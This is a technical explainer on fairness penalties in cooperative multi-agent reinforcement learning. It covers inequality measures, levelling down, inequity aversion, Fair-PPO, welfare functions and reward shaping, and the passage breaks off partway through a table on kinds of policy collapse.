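# Fairness penalties in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and whether scheduling them prevents early collapse

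## Shared rewards and how fairness among agents is measured

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to do a job together. The training software gives them a shared score, called the reward, and adjusts each agent to increase it. The shared reward doesn't determine how the benefits or the work are divided, and sometimes one agent gets nearly all the benefits or does nearly all the work. Designers can discourage this by subtracting a fairness penalty from the reward when the division is uneven. They multiply the penalty by a weight, β. If β is too high too early in training, the agents may end up equal only because none of them achieves anything. Some researchers therefore raise β gradually or adjust it during training. Judging whether that works requires understanding how the agents learn and how the division of rewards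 is summarized as a single number.

### Learning from one reward

In a team of four warehouse robots that deliver parcels, the state is the whole situation at one moment, including where the robots and parcels are and how much charge each battery holds. An action is what a robot does next, such as moving left or lifting a parcel, and a policy is the rule by which it picks actions. After each step the robot receives a reward, here 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise. Its return is the sum of its rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. The return is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Learning means changing the policy to raise the expected return.

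In a team, the agents share one reward, and each observes only part of the state. The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which each agent chooses an action based on its own partial view, the joint action changes the state, and the team receives one reward. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) explains that a single observation is often not enough to act well, so a policy usually maps an agent's whole history of observations and actions to its next action. The number of possible joint policies then grows doubly exponentially with the length of the task, so practical methods use approximations.

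Most of these methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, in a simulator or laboratory, the algorithm can use any information available there, including the full state and the other agents' policies. Afterwards each agent acts alone, using only its own history. Any measure of inequality needs every agent's share at once, which a central trainer has but a robot on the warehouse floor does not. One workaround, from Jiang and Lu's *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), is for neighbouring agents to exchange running averages until each has an estimate of the team's mean.

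Three learning algorithms recur in this literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, PPO, a single-agent method that makes actions more probable when they turn out better than expected. PPO takes several passes over each batch of experience. It clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, for instance to within 20 per cent of 1, which removes the incentive for a large change in one update.

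MAPPO is the multi-agent version of PPO. Each agent's policy works from local observations, while a separate network that predicts future return receives global information. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* that this second network is used only during training, so the agents can act without it.

QMIX (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) trains one network per agent to score that agent's possible actions, and a mixing network to combine the scores into one team value. The mixing network is restricted so that the team value never falls when an agent's score rises. As a result, when each agent takes its own top-scoring action, their joint action has the highest team value.

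QMIX's training fits only the combination of its per-agent scores to the team's return, so an individual score does not measure that agent's share of the reward. Amato notes that in the simpler method QMIX extends, which adds the scores up, an individual score can be arbitrary.

### Who gets what

Suppose the four robots deliver 0, 4, 6 and 10 parcels over one shift. Under a shared reward, each robot receives 1 for every parcel that any of them delivers, so each has an undiscounted return of 20. Their returns would also be 20 if each had delivered five parcels, or if one robot had delivered them all. Returns in the strict sense are therefore always equal in such a team, so comparing them can't measure fairness.

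To measure fairness among agents that share a reward, researchers also track a separate amount for each agent. These individual amounts are often already available. In the simulated football matches on which Yu and colleagues tested MAPPO, the shared reward is the sum of rewards computed for each player. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, likewise split the team reward into each agent's contribution, and found that maximising the total produced unfair individual outcomes. In later discussions of fairness, an agent's "return" means its individual amount.

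A scheduling task from Jiang and Lu shows that a team can earn a high total reward and still divide it very unequally. Four agents move about a five-by-five grid that contains one resource. An agent earns 1 for each step it spends on the resource's cell, which holds one agent at a time. Agents that learned from the team's average reward kept the resource in use 84 per cent of the time, but the highest-earning agent averaged 0.46 per step and the lowest-earning 0.05. A single central policy trained on the same average kept the resource in use only 61 per cent of the time and divided the reward less equally, with 0.53 for the highest-earning agent and 0 for the lowest. Taking turns inevitably wastes some steps, and the shared reward does not compensate for them because it is the same whichever agent occupies the cell.

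Early advantages can make rewards more unequal over time. In a game from the same study, ten Pac-Man-like eaters of slightly different sizes and speeds chase three ghosts. Each ghost caught is worth 1, and a new one immediately appears elsewhere. Each catch also makes the eater larger and faster, up to a cap, so its next catch is easier. When every eater learned for its own benefit, the poorest finished with about 1 ghost and the richest with about 202, out of a total of 791. These eaters had individual rewards, so the result demonstrates a feedback loop in the environment, not an effect of sharing rewards. However, a shared total would not show how unevenly the 791 ghosts were divided.

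Advantages can also accumulate without any such loop. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) describes two self-interested players who repeat a game in which whoever moves first gets 2 and the other gets 1. After ten rounds, the totals are 20 and 10 if the same player always moves first, or 15 each if they alternate. When the same player always moves first, the gap widens every round but that player's share stays at two thirds, whereas the ghost-eaters' shares become more unequal over time. The usual measures of inequality are based on shares, so they do not register a gap that grows while the shares stay constant.

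### What studies equalise

Some studies even out returns. Jiang and Lu, for example, use each agent's average reward per step so far. Others consider quantities to be minimized, such as the waiting times of cars at traffic lights in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021). That paper also defines fairness over the users a system serves rather than the agents that run it, since one traffic light affects many drivers.

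*AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) instead measures fairness by workload. It simulates a hospital team whose members share a reward for progress in resuscitating a patient, and it balances the number of tasks each member completes. Completing more tasks is not clearly good or bad for an agent, so someone has to judge whether a member with few tasks is lucky or sidelined, which a formula can't determine.

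The same disagreement arose in computer networking decades before these studies. In *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination*, Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984) observed that some engineers wanted equal delay for all users and others wanted equal throughput. They split the problem into two steps, first choosing the quantity and then choosing a formula for how evenly it is spread.

### Four formulas

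The n agents receive shares x₁, …, xₙ, with mean μ. The robots' shares are 0, 4, 6 and 10, so n = 4 and μ = 5.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, averages the gaps between all pairs of agents and compares the result with the mean:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

The differences within the six pairs of robots are 4, 6, 10, 2, 6 and 4, which add up to 32. The double sum counts each pair twice, so G = 64/160 = 0.40. G is 0 when all agents have equal shares and 1 − 1/n when one agent has everything. This maximum is 0.75 for four agents and approaches 1 only in large teams.

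The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

CV = √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)² / n) / μ

The robots' squared deviations add up to 52, so CV = √13/5 = 0.72. The CV is 0 when all agents have equal shares and √(n − 1) when one agent has everything. Jiang and Lu divide by n − 1 instead of n, which would give 0.83 here, a large enough difference to spoil a comparison between studies.

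Jain's index runs the other way, with 1 for perfect equality:

J = (Σᵢ xᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ xᵢ²)

For the robots this is 400/608, or 0.66. The index equals 1/(1 + CV²), so for teams of any size it always ranks two allocations by evenness in the same order as the coefficient of variation (CV, with n in the denominator). Jain and colleagues preferred their version because it stays between 0 and 1 and is easy to interpret. If k of n people share a sum equally and the rest get nothing, the index is k/n. For example, if 10 people out of 100 get $2 each and the rest get nothing, it is 0.10. Its minimum is therefore 1/n, when one agent has everything.

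That floor matters when reading results from small teams. In Ekpo and colleagues' hospital simulation, which has three agents, plain QMIX succeeded at the task 83 per cent of the time with a workload index of 0.33. This is the lowest index three agents can get and, at face value, means that one agent did practically all the work that counted. The reported spread of 0.10 is puzzling, because no three-agent workload can score below a third. Perhaps the average includes episodes in which no agent completed a task, recorded as zero.

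The min–max ratio is the simplest of the four, the smallest share divided by the largest:

M = minᵢ xᵢ / maxᵢ xᵢ

The ratio M is the smallest share divided by the largest, so M = 0 here because one robot delivered nothing. M does not depend on the shares in between. For example, shares of 1, 3 and 5 score 0.2, and so do shares of 1, 4 and 5.

| Shares | Total | Gini | Coefficient of variation | Jain's index | Min–max ratio |
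|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 6, 10 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0, 40, 60, 100 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 20 | 20 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 5, 7, 11 | 24 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

All four formulas assume that no share is negative, which can easily fail in reinforcement learning because designers often write penalties as negative rewards. Shares of −1, −3 and −5 have the same Jain's index as shares of 1, 3 and 5, but their Gini coefficient is negative. If positive and negative shares average to zero, the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation are undefined because both divide by the mean.

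The choice of quantity to measure can change the fairness score more than any change in behaviour does. If 0, 4, 6 and 10 are hours of delay, their Gini coefficient is 0.40. If the same outcome is recorded as hours saved against a limit of 20, the shares become 20, 16, 14 and 10, and the coefficient falls to 0.13. Jain and colleagues worked through a similar case for users who share one network route. Each user had an allowance of packets in transit, and the largest allowance was three times the smallest. The network scored a perfect 1 for delay whatever the allowances were, but could score as low as 0.75 for throughput.

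### Scale, zero and Pareto dominance

None of the four measures changes when every share is multiplied by the same positive number, because the number cancels from the top and bottom of each fraction. Jain and colleagues required this of a fairness index, arguing that the index should not depend on whether one counts in dollars or pennies. They rejected plain variance because it becomes 10,000 times larger when dollars are converted to pennies.

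These measures give four agents with a reward of 1 each the same score as four agents with 100 each. Ignoring scale in this way is sensible when dividing a fixed sum, but the total reward of a team of learning agents depends on how well they perform. If every agent's reward falls a hundredfold, the fairness score stays the same.

If every share is zero, each of the four fractions is 0/0, which is undefined. Ekpo and colleagues explicitly exclude this case when they define Jain's index. A program still has to return some number, so programmers commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator. The Gini coefficient and Jain's index of an idle team then both come out as 0, which means perfect equality for Gini but extreme inequality for Jain's index, whose minimum is above 0. If four agents instead have a thousandth of a parcel each, they are perfectly equal by every measure.

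These measures do not account for Pareto dominance, a concept from economics. One allocation Pareto-dominates another if no agent is worse off in it and at least one is better off. In the table, the shares 1, 5, 7 and 11 dominate 1, 1, 1 and 1, yet all four measures give the equal shares a higher, perfect score.

None of these measures respects Pareto dominance. If the busiest robot delivers an eleventh parcel and the others deliver as many as before, Jain's index falls from 0.66 to 0.64. Jain and colleagues showed that a small increase in one agent's share raises the index if that share is below Σxᵢ²/Σxᵢ and lowers it if the share is above. For the robots this threshold is 7.6, so a small increase for the robot with 6 parcels raises the index, even though that robot is already above the average of 5, while any increase for the robot with 10 lowers it.

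Zimmer and colleagues object to measuring fairness by the coefficient of variation alone because, without a requirement of efficiency, giving every user nothing would score as well as giving every user 100. They instead use a welfare function, a formula that scores the whole allocation and rises when any share grows or when the spread narrows.

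## What a fairness term does to the allocation that agents learn

A simpler alternative to a welfare function is a penalty on dispersion, measured for example by the Gini coefficient or by the gap between the richest and poorest agents:

training reward = team reward − β × dispersion

Every agent then learns from the same reduced reward. The penalty changes which allocation scores highest, and therefore what the agents learn if training succeeds. It also changes the feedback each agent gets during training. A penalty can rank allocations sensibly and still give an individual agent almost no information about what to do differently.

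### Levelling down

Suppose two agents can choose among three joint policies, with returns of (10, 2), (6, 5) and (2, 2). The training software scores each allocation as the total return minus β times the difference between the two returns, so the scores are 12 − 8β, 11 − β and 4.

| Allocation | Total | Gap | Score at β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 12 | 8 | 11.2 | 8 | −4 | −52 |
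| (6, 5) | 11 | 1 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 9 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Moving from (10, 2) to (6, 5) lowers total return by 1 and narrows the gap by 7, so (6, 5) scores higher once β exceeds 1/7. Moving from (6, 5) to (2, 2) lowers total return by another 7 and reduces the gap from 1 to 0, which raises the score only if β exceeds 7. When β is between 1/7 and 7, (6, 5) scores highest of the three, which is presumably what the penalty's designer wanted.

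That range exists only if (6, 5) is available. If the task doesn't allow it, or the agents haven't discovered it yet, the choice is between (10, 2) and (2, 2), and (2, 2) scores higher as soon as β exceeds 1. Choosing (2, 2) leaves the first agent with 8 less and the second with no more than before. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means removing an inequality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. It is also one way early collapse can happen, since a team that has only begun to learn has few good allocations to choose from.

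Rewriting the score shows where the trouble starts. For two agents, the total minus β times the gap equals

(1 + β) × smaller share + (1 − β) × larger share

When β is above 1, the larger share has a negative coefficient, and the richer agent can improve the score by throwing reward away. This threshold is lower in bigger teams if the penalty adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents. The largest share then appears in n − 1 gaps, so its coefficient is 1 − β(n − 1), which is negative when β exceeds 1/(n − 1). With fifty agents the threshold is 1/49, so a weight that worked for two agents could cause levelling down.

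The thresholds also depend on the measure of dispersion, so penalty weights from studies that use different measures can't be compared directly. With the Gini coefficient in place of the gap, (6, 5) overtakes (10, 2) at a β of about 3.5, and (2, 2) overtakes (6, 5) only at 154. If (6, 5) is not available, (2, 2) overtakes (10, 2) at 24.

A penalty that is too weak has no effect on the choice. At β = 0.1 the agents lose 0.8 to the penalty at (10, 2) and still do better than they would at (6, 5). Ekpo and colleagues describe this problem in their hospital simulation, where agents trained with QMIX and a fixed penalty may settle into specialised roles and accept the penalty. Jain's index for workload was 0.43 with a penalty weight of 10 and 0.47 with a weight of 30, a difference much smaller than the reported spread of either figure.

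### One penalty for fifty agents

When fifty robots share a penalty, it depends on what all of them did. Suppose one robot leaves a parcel for a colleague that has delivered less. The penalty falls slightly, but the other 49 robots also behaved differently in that run, which moved the penalty too. If each robot's effect varies independently and by a similar amount, the other 49 together produce about 49 times as much variance as the first robot does. Averaging over k runs divides that variance by k, so the robot needs about 49 runs to bring the others' noise down to the size of its own effect.

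The same arithmetic applies to any common reward. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows mathematically that the variance of an agent's policy update grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) similarly concludes that, with PPO, a larger team needs more data to keep the same signal-to-noise ratio. The exact growth depends on how the agents' results are correlated, because correlated noise does not average out as independent noise does.

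Averaging the reward over the team does not solve the problem. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) proves that a team's average reward approaches the overall mean as the team grows, regardless of what any particular agent did. The average becomes steadier only because it no longer reflects individual behaviour.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measures this effect in teams of language models. Before training, an estimate of one agent's contribution had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. The lower noise did not improve training in the three-agent teams. In the nine-agent teams, a signal that compared identical copies of an agent within the same team beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, although both had the same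 expected update.

These works concern task rewards, but a shared fairness penalty reaches the agents in the same way. An extra parcel raises the team's total whoever delivers it, but it raises dispersion if that robot was well ahead and lowers dispersion if it was behind. A robot that can't observe the others' totals may therefore get opposite feedback for the same action in two runs that look identical to it.

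One remedy is to give each agent only the part of the score that depends on it. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe difference rewards, which capture an agent's contribution to the performance of the whole system. The usual calculation takes the team's score and subtracts the score the team would have had without that agent. Suppose a dispersion penalty adds up the gaps between all pairs of robots, and four robots have delivered 0, 4, 6 and 10 parcels. The gaps total 32. Without the robot that delivered 10 parcels they total 12, so that robot's part is 20. The idle robot's part is also 20, and the other two robots' parts are 12 each. The busiest robot can reduce its part by delivering less and the idle robot by delivering more, so each now gets feedback on its own change.

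### Charging agents for being behind or ahead

Inequity aversion gives individual feedback of this kind. The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed it in 1999 as a model of human preferences, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it to reinforcement learning. With β_behind and β_ahead as the two penalty weights, agent i learns from

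uᵢ = rᵢ − β_behind/(n − 1) × Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β_ahead/(n − 1) × Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, the x's are the amounts being compared, and each sum covers the other n − 1 agents. The robot with 4 parcels trails two others by 2 and 6 and leads one by 4, so its average shortfall is 8/3 and its average lead is 4/3. If the two weights are equal, the total penalty is proportional to 2 + 6 + 4 = 12, which is the robot's part of the summed gaps.

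In the original economic model every player is paid once, at the same time. In a longer game, agents collect rewards at different moments, and comparing single steps would make whoever had just eaten an apple look rich. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, which they update at every step t by

eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

The discount factor γ and a second constant λ determine how quickly old rewards fade. Every agent can observe the smoothed rewards of all agents.

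Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents that each learned from its own reward rather than a shared team reward. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Penalizing agents for getting more reward than others worked well in this game, because an agent could reduce its penalty by cleaning, which produced apples for the others. The groups found solutions in which two of the five agents consistently cleaned. Penalizing agents for getting less reward than others did not help.

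The pattern was different in Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many in one place. Agents could fine each other, and each fine took 1 reward from the agent that imposed it and 50 from the agent that received it. A penalty for being behind made fining worthwhile, and even one agent with this penalty in a group of five could restrain the others' picking. However, the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. The penalty for being ahead helped only a little, because an agent's lead depended on a rapidly changing arrangement of apples.

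The three allocations help explain why fining was attractive. After the charge, the poorer agent's reward is 2 − 8β_behind at (10, 2) and 2 at (2, 2). With any positive β_behind, the poorer agent therefore scores better if the richer one loses 8, even though its own payoff stays at 2. If β_behind is above 3, the poorer agent scores better at (2, 2) than even at (6, 5), where its payoff before the charge is 5. The richer agent scores better at (2, 2) than at (10, 2) only when β_ahead exceeds 1. The charge for being behind therefore triggers levelling down much more easily, provided the poorer agent can hurt the richer one. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a weight of 5 for being behind and 0.05 for being ahead.

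They also observed levelling down directly. In a two-player game, the richer player starts with twice as many apples, and the poorer one can press a button that removes any apples the richer player has not yet collected. Self-interested agents did not press it, but agents penalised for being behind did, even though they gained no apples by it. In another game, agents penalised for being ahead gave away some of their own apples.

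When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared in both Cleanup and Harvest. They conclude that inequity aversion helps partly because it gives agents an immediate signal about behaviour whose harm comes much later.

Agents can also get individual feedback through changes to their policy updates instead of their rewards. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, point out that agents with restructured rewards may cooperate while the task's own rewards remain unequal, for example when some agents always clean and others always eat. Their method compares two updates to an agent's policy, one that would raise its own return and one that would raise the team's average. If the two conflict, the method follows the update that serves the lower of the two returns, after removing the component that would harm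 the other. Kim and Sycara prove that an agent's return and the team's average converge to the same value, assuming, among other things, that such conflicts keep recurring while the two differ.

### Past and predicted rewards in Fair-PPO

Fair-PPO compares groups of agents. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, divide agents by a sensitive attribute, a characteristic that should not affect their expected reward. In one of their games, for example, half the agents can move only every second turn. The main version of the method subtracts this penalty from PPO's objective:

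β × ( p |Ḡ₁ − Ḡ₀| + q |V̄₁ − V̄₀| )

Ḡ₁ and Ḡ₀ are the average total rewards of the two groups over the last episode. V̄₁ and V̄₀ are the averages of what each agent's value network, the part of PPO that predicts future return, expects from the current state. The numbers p and q set the balance between past and predicted rewards. (La Malfa and colleagues write λ for the overall weight and α and β for the two parts.)

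Their reason for including predictions is that a penalty based only on collected rewards can limit learning, particularly in random environments and early in training. An untrained agent collects little reward, much of it by luck, so the gap in past rewards may not reflect what the policies will do later. Predictions also change from state to state, whereas the past gap is one number for the whole episode. But the value network also starts untrained, so its first predictions may be no better a guide than the rewards. The predicted part seems most useful a little later, when the network has learned something but results are still erratic.

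PPO improves a policy by following the gradient of its objective, so a fairness penalty changes behaviour only if it affects that gradient. A gap in past rewards is a fixed number by the time of the update, so subtracting it from the objective leaves the gradient unchanged. An implementation has to connect the gap to the actions that produced it, for instance by adjusting the rewards or the estimates of how good each action was. The predicted gap does have a gradient, but it runs through the value network, so training can shrink the predicted gap by making the predictions more equal without making the outcomes more equal.

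Comparing group averages also hides inequality within groups. Suppose two slow robots have 0 and 10 parcels and two fast ones have 4 and 6. Both groups average 5, so the part of the penalty based on past rewards is zero. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same title, instead added up the absolute differences between pairs of agents, which total 20 here for pairs with one robot from each group. Switching to averages fits the aim of removing a disadvantage linked to slow movement, but a designer who wants every agent to have a similar share needs a different penalty.

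La Malfa and colleagues offer two other versions of the penalty. One compares each agent's return with the return it would have had if every agent's sensitive attribute were reversed. The other compares the groups separately within each category of a legitimate attribute, such as a patient's medical priority. In every version, a central calculation supplies the penalty to learners that otherwise train separately, so Fair-PPO does not by itself solve the problem of a common signal.

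### Welfare functions

A welfare function needs no separate fairness penalty. The welfare functions that Zimmer and colleagues use respect Pareto dominance, and their score stays the same when two users swap returns. The score also rises when a better-off user transfers some return to a worse-off one, as long as the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. Economists call this last property the Pigou–Dalton principle.

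The generalised Gini function has all three properties. It sorts the shares from smallest to largest and gives the smaller ones more weight:

W(x) = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, (10, 2) scores 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 10 = 4.67, (6, 5) scores 5.33, and (2, 2) scores 2. If (6, 5) is unavailable, (10, 2) scores highest. No positive weights can make (2, 2) score highest, because both agents get more at (6, 5), and at (10, 2) one agent gets more while the other gets the same.

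These scores are half of what the gap penalty gives at β = 1/3. For two agents, a generalised Gini function is a gap penalty with β between 0 and 1. It prevents levelling down by ruling out weights that would make one agent's gain count as a loss. If the weights are 1 and 0, only the smaller share counts, so (10, 2) and (2, 2) tie at 2. Strictly positive weights break the tie in favour of (10, 2).

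The other common family is α-fairness, which adds up a transformed version of each share:

W(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σᵢ log xᵢ when α = 1

A higher α means greater aversion to inequality. At α = 1, allocations are ranked by the product of their shares, which is 20 for (10, 2), 30 for (6, 5) and 4 for (2, 2). The top-ranked allocation changes from (10, 2) to (6, 5) at an α of about 0.34. As α grows without limit, the ranking depends first on the worst-off agent, then on the next worst-off, and so on, but (2, 2) still never ranks first.

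Welfare functions also determine how much a small gain for each agent counts in the next update. For the generalised Gini function, this is the weight for the agent's rank. For α-fairness, it is xᵢ^(−α). At (10, 2) with α = 1, a small gain for the poorer agent counts five times as much as the same gain for the richer one, and with α = 2 it counts 25 times as much. A gain for the richer agent still raises the objective, whereas under a gap penalty with β above 1 the same gain lowers it.

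Using these weights requires an estimate of each agent's return. *Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) optimises a generalised Gini function with PPO agents that learn independently from local observations, and uses the team reward to approximate each agent's own reward. This brings back the difficulty of the shared return, because the more closely the agents' estimates follow the same number, the less useful their ranking is for identifying who is worse off.

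α-fairness is difficult to use when returns are near zero, where many agents begin, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and the factor xᵢ^(−α) becomes very large. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes positive rewards. In its method, each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected return plus a fraction of the sum of the logarithms of the other agents' expected returns.

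Zimmer et al. and Xu et al. both apply the welfare function to expected returns. Suppose a team produces (10, 2) in half its runs and (2, 10) in the other half. Each agent expects 6, so the generalised Gini function with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 gives a score of 6, as if the split were always equal. Scoring each run separately and then averaging gives 4.67. Scoring expected returns is appropriate if agents take part in many runs and can make up for bad ones. If each run affects different people, averaging the per-run scores is closer to what they experience.

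### Why reward shaping's guarantee does not apply

Adding terms to a reward is an old technique in reinforcement learning, known as reward shaping. Its usual purpose is to speed up learning without changing the goal, and it can go wrong. An agent that gets a bonus for every step towards a target, and no deduction for moving away, may learn to go round in circles collecting bonuses. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

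F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run, the discounted bonuses are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). This sum is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so the best policy is still the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that bonuses of any other form can make a worse policy look best unless one knows more about the task.

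Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents. What stays the same is the set of Nash equilibria, the joint policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. A task may have several equilibria, however, and shaping can change which one the agents reach because it affects what they try during learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, then allowed the potential itself to change over time:

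F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The intermediate terms still cancel if each bonus uses the potentials of its two states at the times the agent visited them. The bonuses then sum to −Φ(s₀, t₀), and the guarantee holds even if the potential never converges.

The guarantee also extends to bonuses that depend on the past. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the potential over the history of visited states, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives ways to convert arbitrary added rewards into potential form. A fairness term could therefore take this form, but it would then leave the optimal policies unchanged, when its purpose is to change them.

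To see why, suppose the two-agent team's potential is −β times the gap so far, and ignore discounting. The agents start level, so the potential starts at zero. As they move towards (10, 2), the gap grows to 8 and the fairness term subtracts a total of 8β from their reward. For the guarantee to hold in a run that ends, the potential must return to zero at the end, so the last step adds the 8β back. The score of (10, 2) is then 12, as it was without the fairness term, and it remains the best allocation. If the 8β is not added back, the score is 12 − 8β, as under the original gap penalty.

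A fairness penalty works only if it changes which policy is best, but the guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only terms that leave the best policy unchanged. The result about changing potentials therefore gives no assurance about a fairness weight that changes during training. A fairness term in potential form might still be useful in a task with several equally productive equilibria, where it could steer learning towards a more even one, but it could not make a team give up any total return for equality.

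### Why history matters

Standard reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the next reward. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) points out that fairness often lacks this property. Suppose someone hands out 24 doughnuts, one at a time, to three children who eat them immediately. The scene looks the same before each doughnut, but the fair choice depends on how many each child has already had. Adding each child's count to the state solves the problem, because the fair choice then depends only on the state.

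With a penalty on unequal accumulated returns, the best allocation can depend on what each agent has already earned. Two robots may meet at the same parcel in two runs, in the same positions and with equally full batteries. Their returns so far are 10 and 2 in the first run, and 2 and 10 in the second. The penalty favors giving the parcel to the robot with the lower return, which is a different robot in each run. A policy that depends only on positions and batteries can't distinguish the two runs.

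Penalising the gap within each step requires no memory but can prevent agents from taking turns. If a resource serves one of two agents at a time, one earns 1 and the other earns 0 in each step they use it. With a gap penalty of weight β, that step scores 1 − β, while an idle step scores 0. When β exceeds 1, leaving the resource unused therefore scores higher, even though alternating would give both agents the same total after every second step. Xu and colleagues make a related criticism of reward shaping for fairness, which they say often rewards behaviour that is fair in the moment and neglects fairness over the whole run.

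The designer also chooses how often to check the totals. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, two countries each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. Under one plan, country A gets 20,000 in each of the first two months and country B gets the same in each of the last two. Under the other, both get 10,000 every month. A single check at the end shows no difference between the plans. Monthly checks on the first plan show gaps between the countries' running totals of 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and zero, which matter if people fall ill while they wait.

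Running totals make learning harder in long tasks. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, show that the range of possible totals grows with every step, so agents keep encountering combinations they have never seen. They propose letting the past fade:

Zᵢ(t) = δ Zᵢ(t − 1) + uᵢ(t), with δ between 0 and 1

Here uᵢ(t) is what agent i gets at step t. If that is at most 1, the fading total can never exceed 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ = 0.9. With four agents and totals rounded to whole units, a 1,000-step task allows about 1,000⁴, or a trillion, combinations of complete totals. Fading totals have about 10,000 combinations, however long the task lasts. In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, learning with complete totals failed as tasks became longer, while learning with fading totals succeeded. They present past discounting as a new way to learn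 fair behaviour, although the smoothed rewards of Hughes and colleagues follow the same equation with γλ in place of δ.

Fading also changes what counts as fair. Suppose Alice receives resources alone for ten steps and then Bob joins. If the rule favours whoever has the lower complete total, Bob gets everything until he catches up. Kumar and Yeoh suggest this may be unfair to Alice because Bob was not there earlier. If the totals fade, Alice's head start matters less over time. But fading would also erase the record of a disadvantage that someone suffered long ago and never recovered from.

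An agent can respond to a penalty on accumulated returns only if it knows how much it has received and how that compares with the others. The smoothed rewards in Hughes and colleagues' games provide both. Jiang and Lu's agents estimate the team mean, so each can know whether it is above or below average, but not which teammate is worst off. If the central trainer uses the totals to calculate the penalty but the agents never observe them, the agents can still learn a fixed routine such as alternating, but not how to compensate a teammate that has had bad luck in a particular run.

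## How a fairness penalty can make a team's policy collapse

A team can settle on a poor allocation even when a better one would score higher, because what agents learn depends on where they start as well as on the reward. In *EcoFair-CH-MARL*, a study of shipping fleets, Alqithami (2026) gives this as a reason to change the penalty weight during training, saying that a schedule should prevent "early collapse to trivial equalisation". But researchers also use "collapse" for other failures, and a schedule that prevents one kind of collapse can make another more likely.

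### Four kinds of collapse

In trivial equalisation, the agents are equal because none of them achieves anything. Early collapse is trivial equalisation that starts early in training and lasts. In loss of exploration, the agents stop trying alternatives, so learning ends before they find a good policy. In early lock-in, one agent gets ahead, the others adapt to it, and the unequal division persists. The mildest case is a temporary drop, where performance falls under the penalty and later recovers.

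| Event | Team return | Division | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial equalisation | Near zero | Equal | Stays there |
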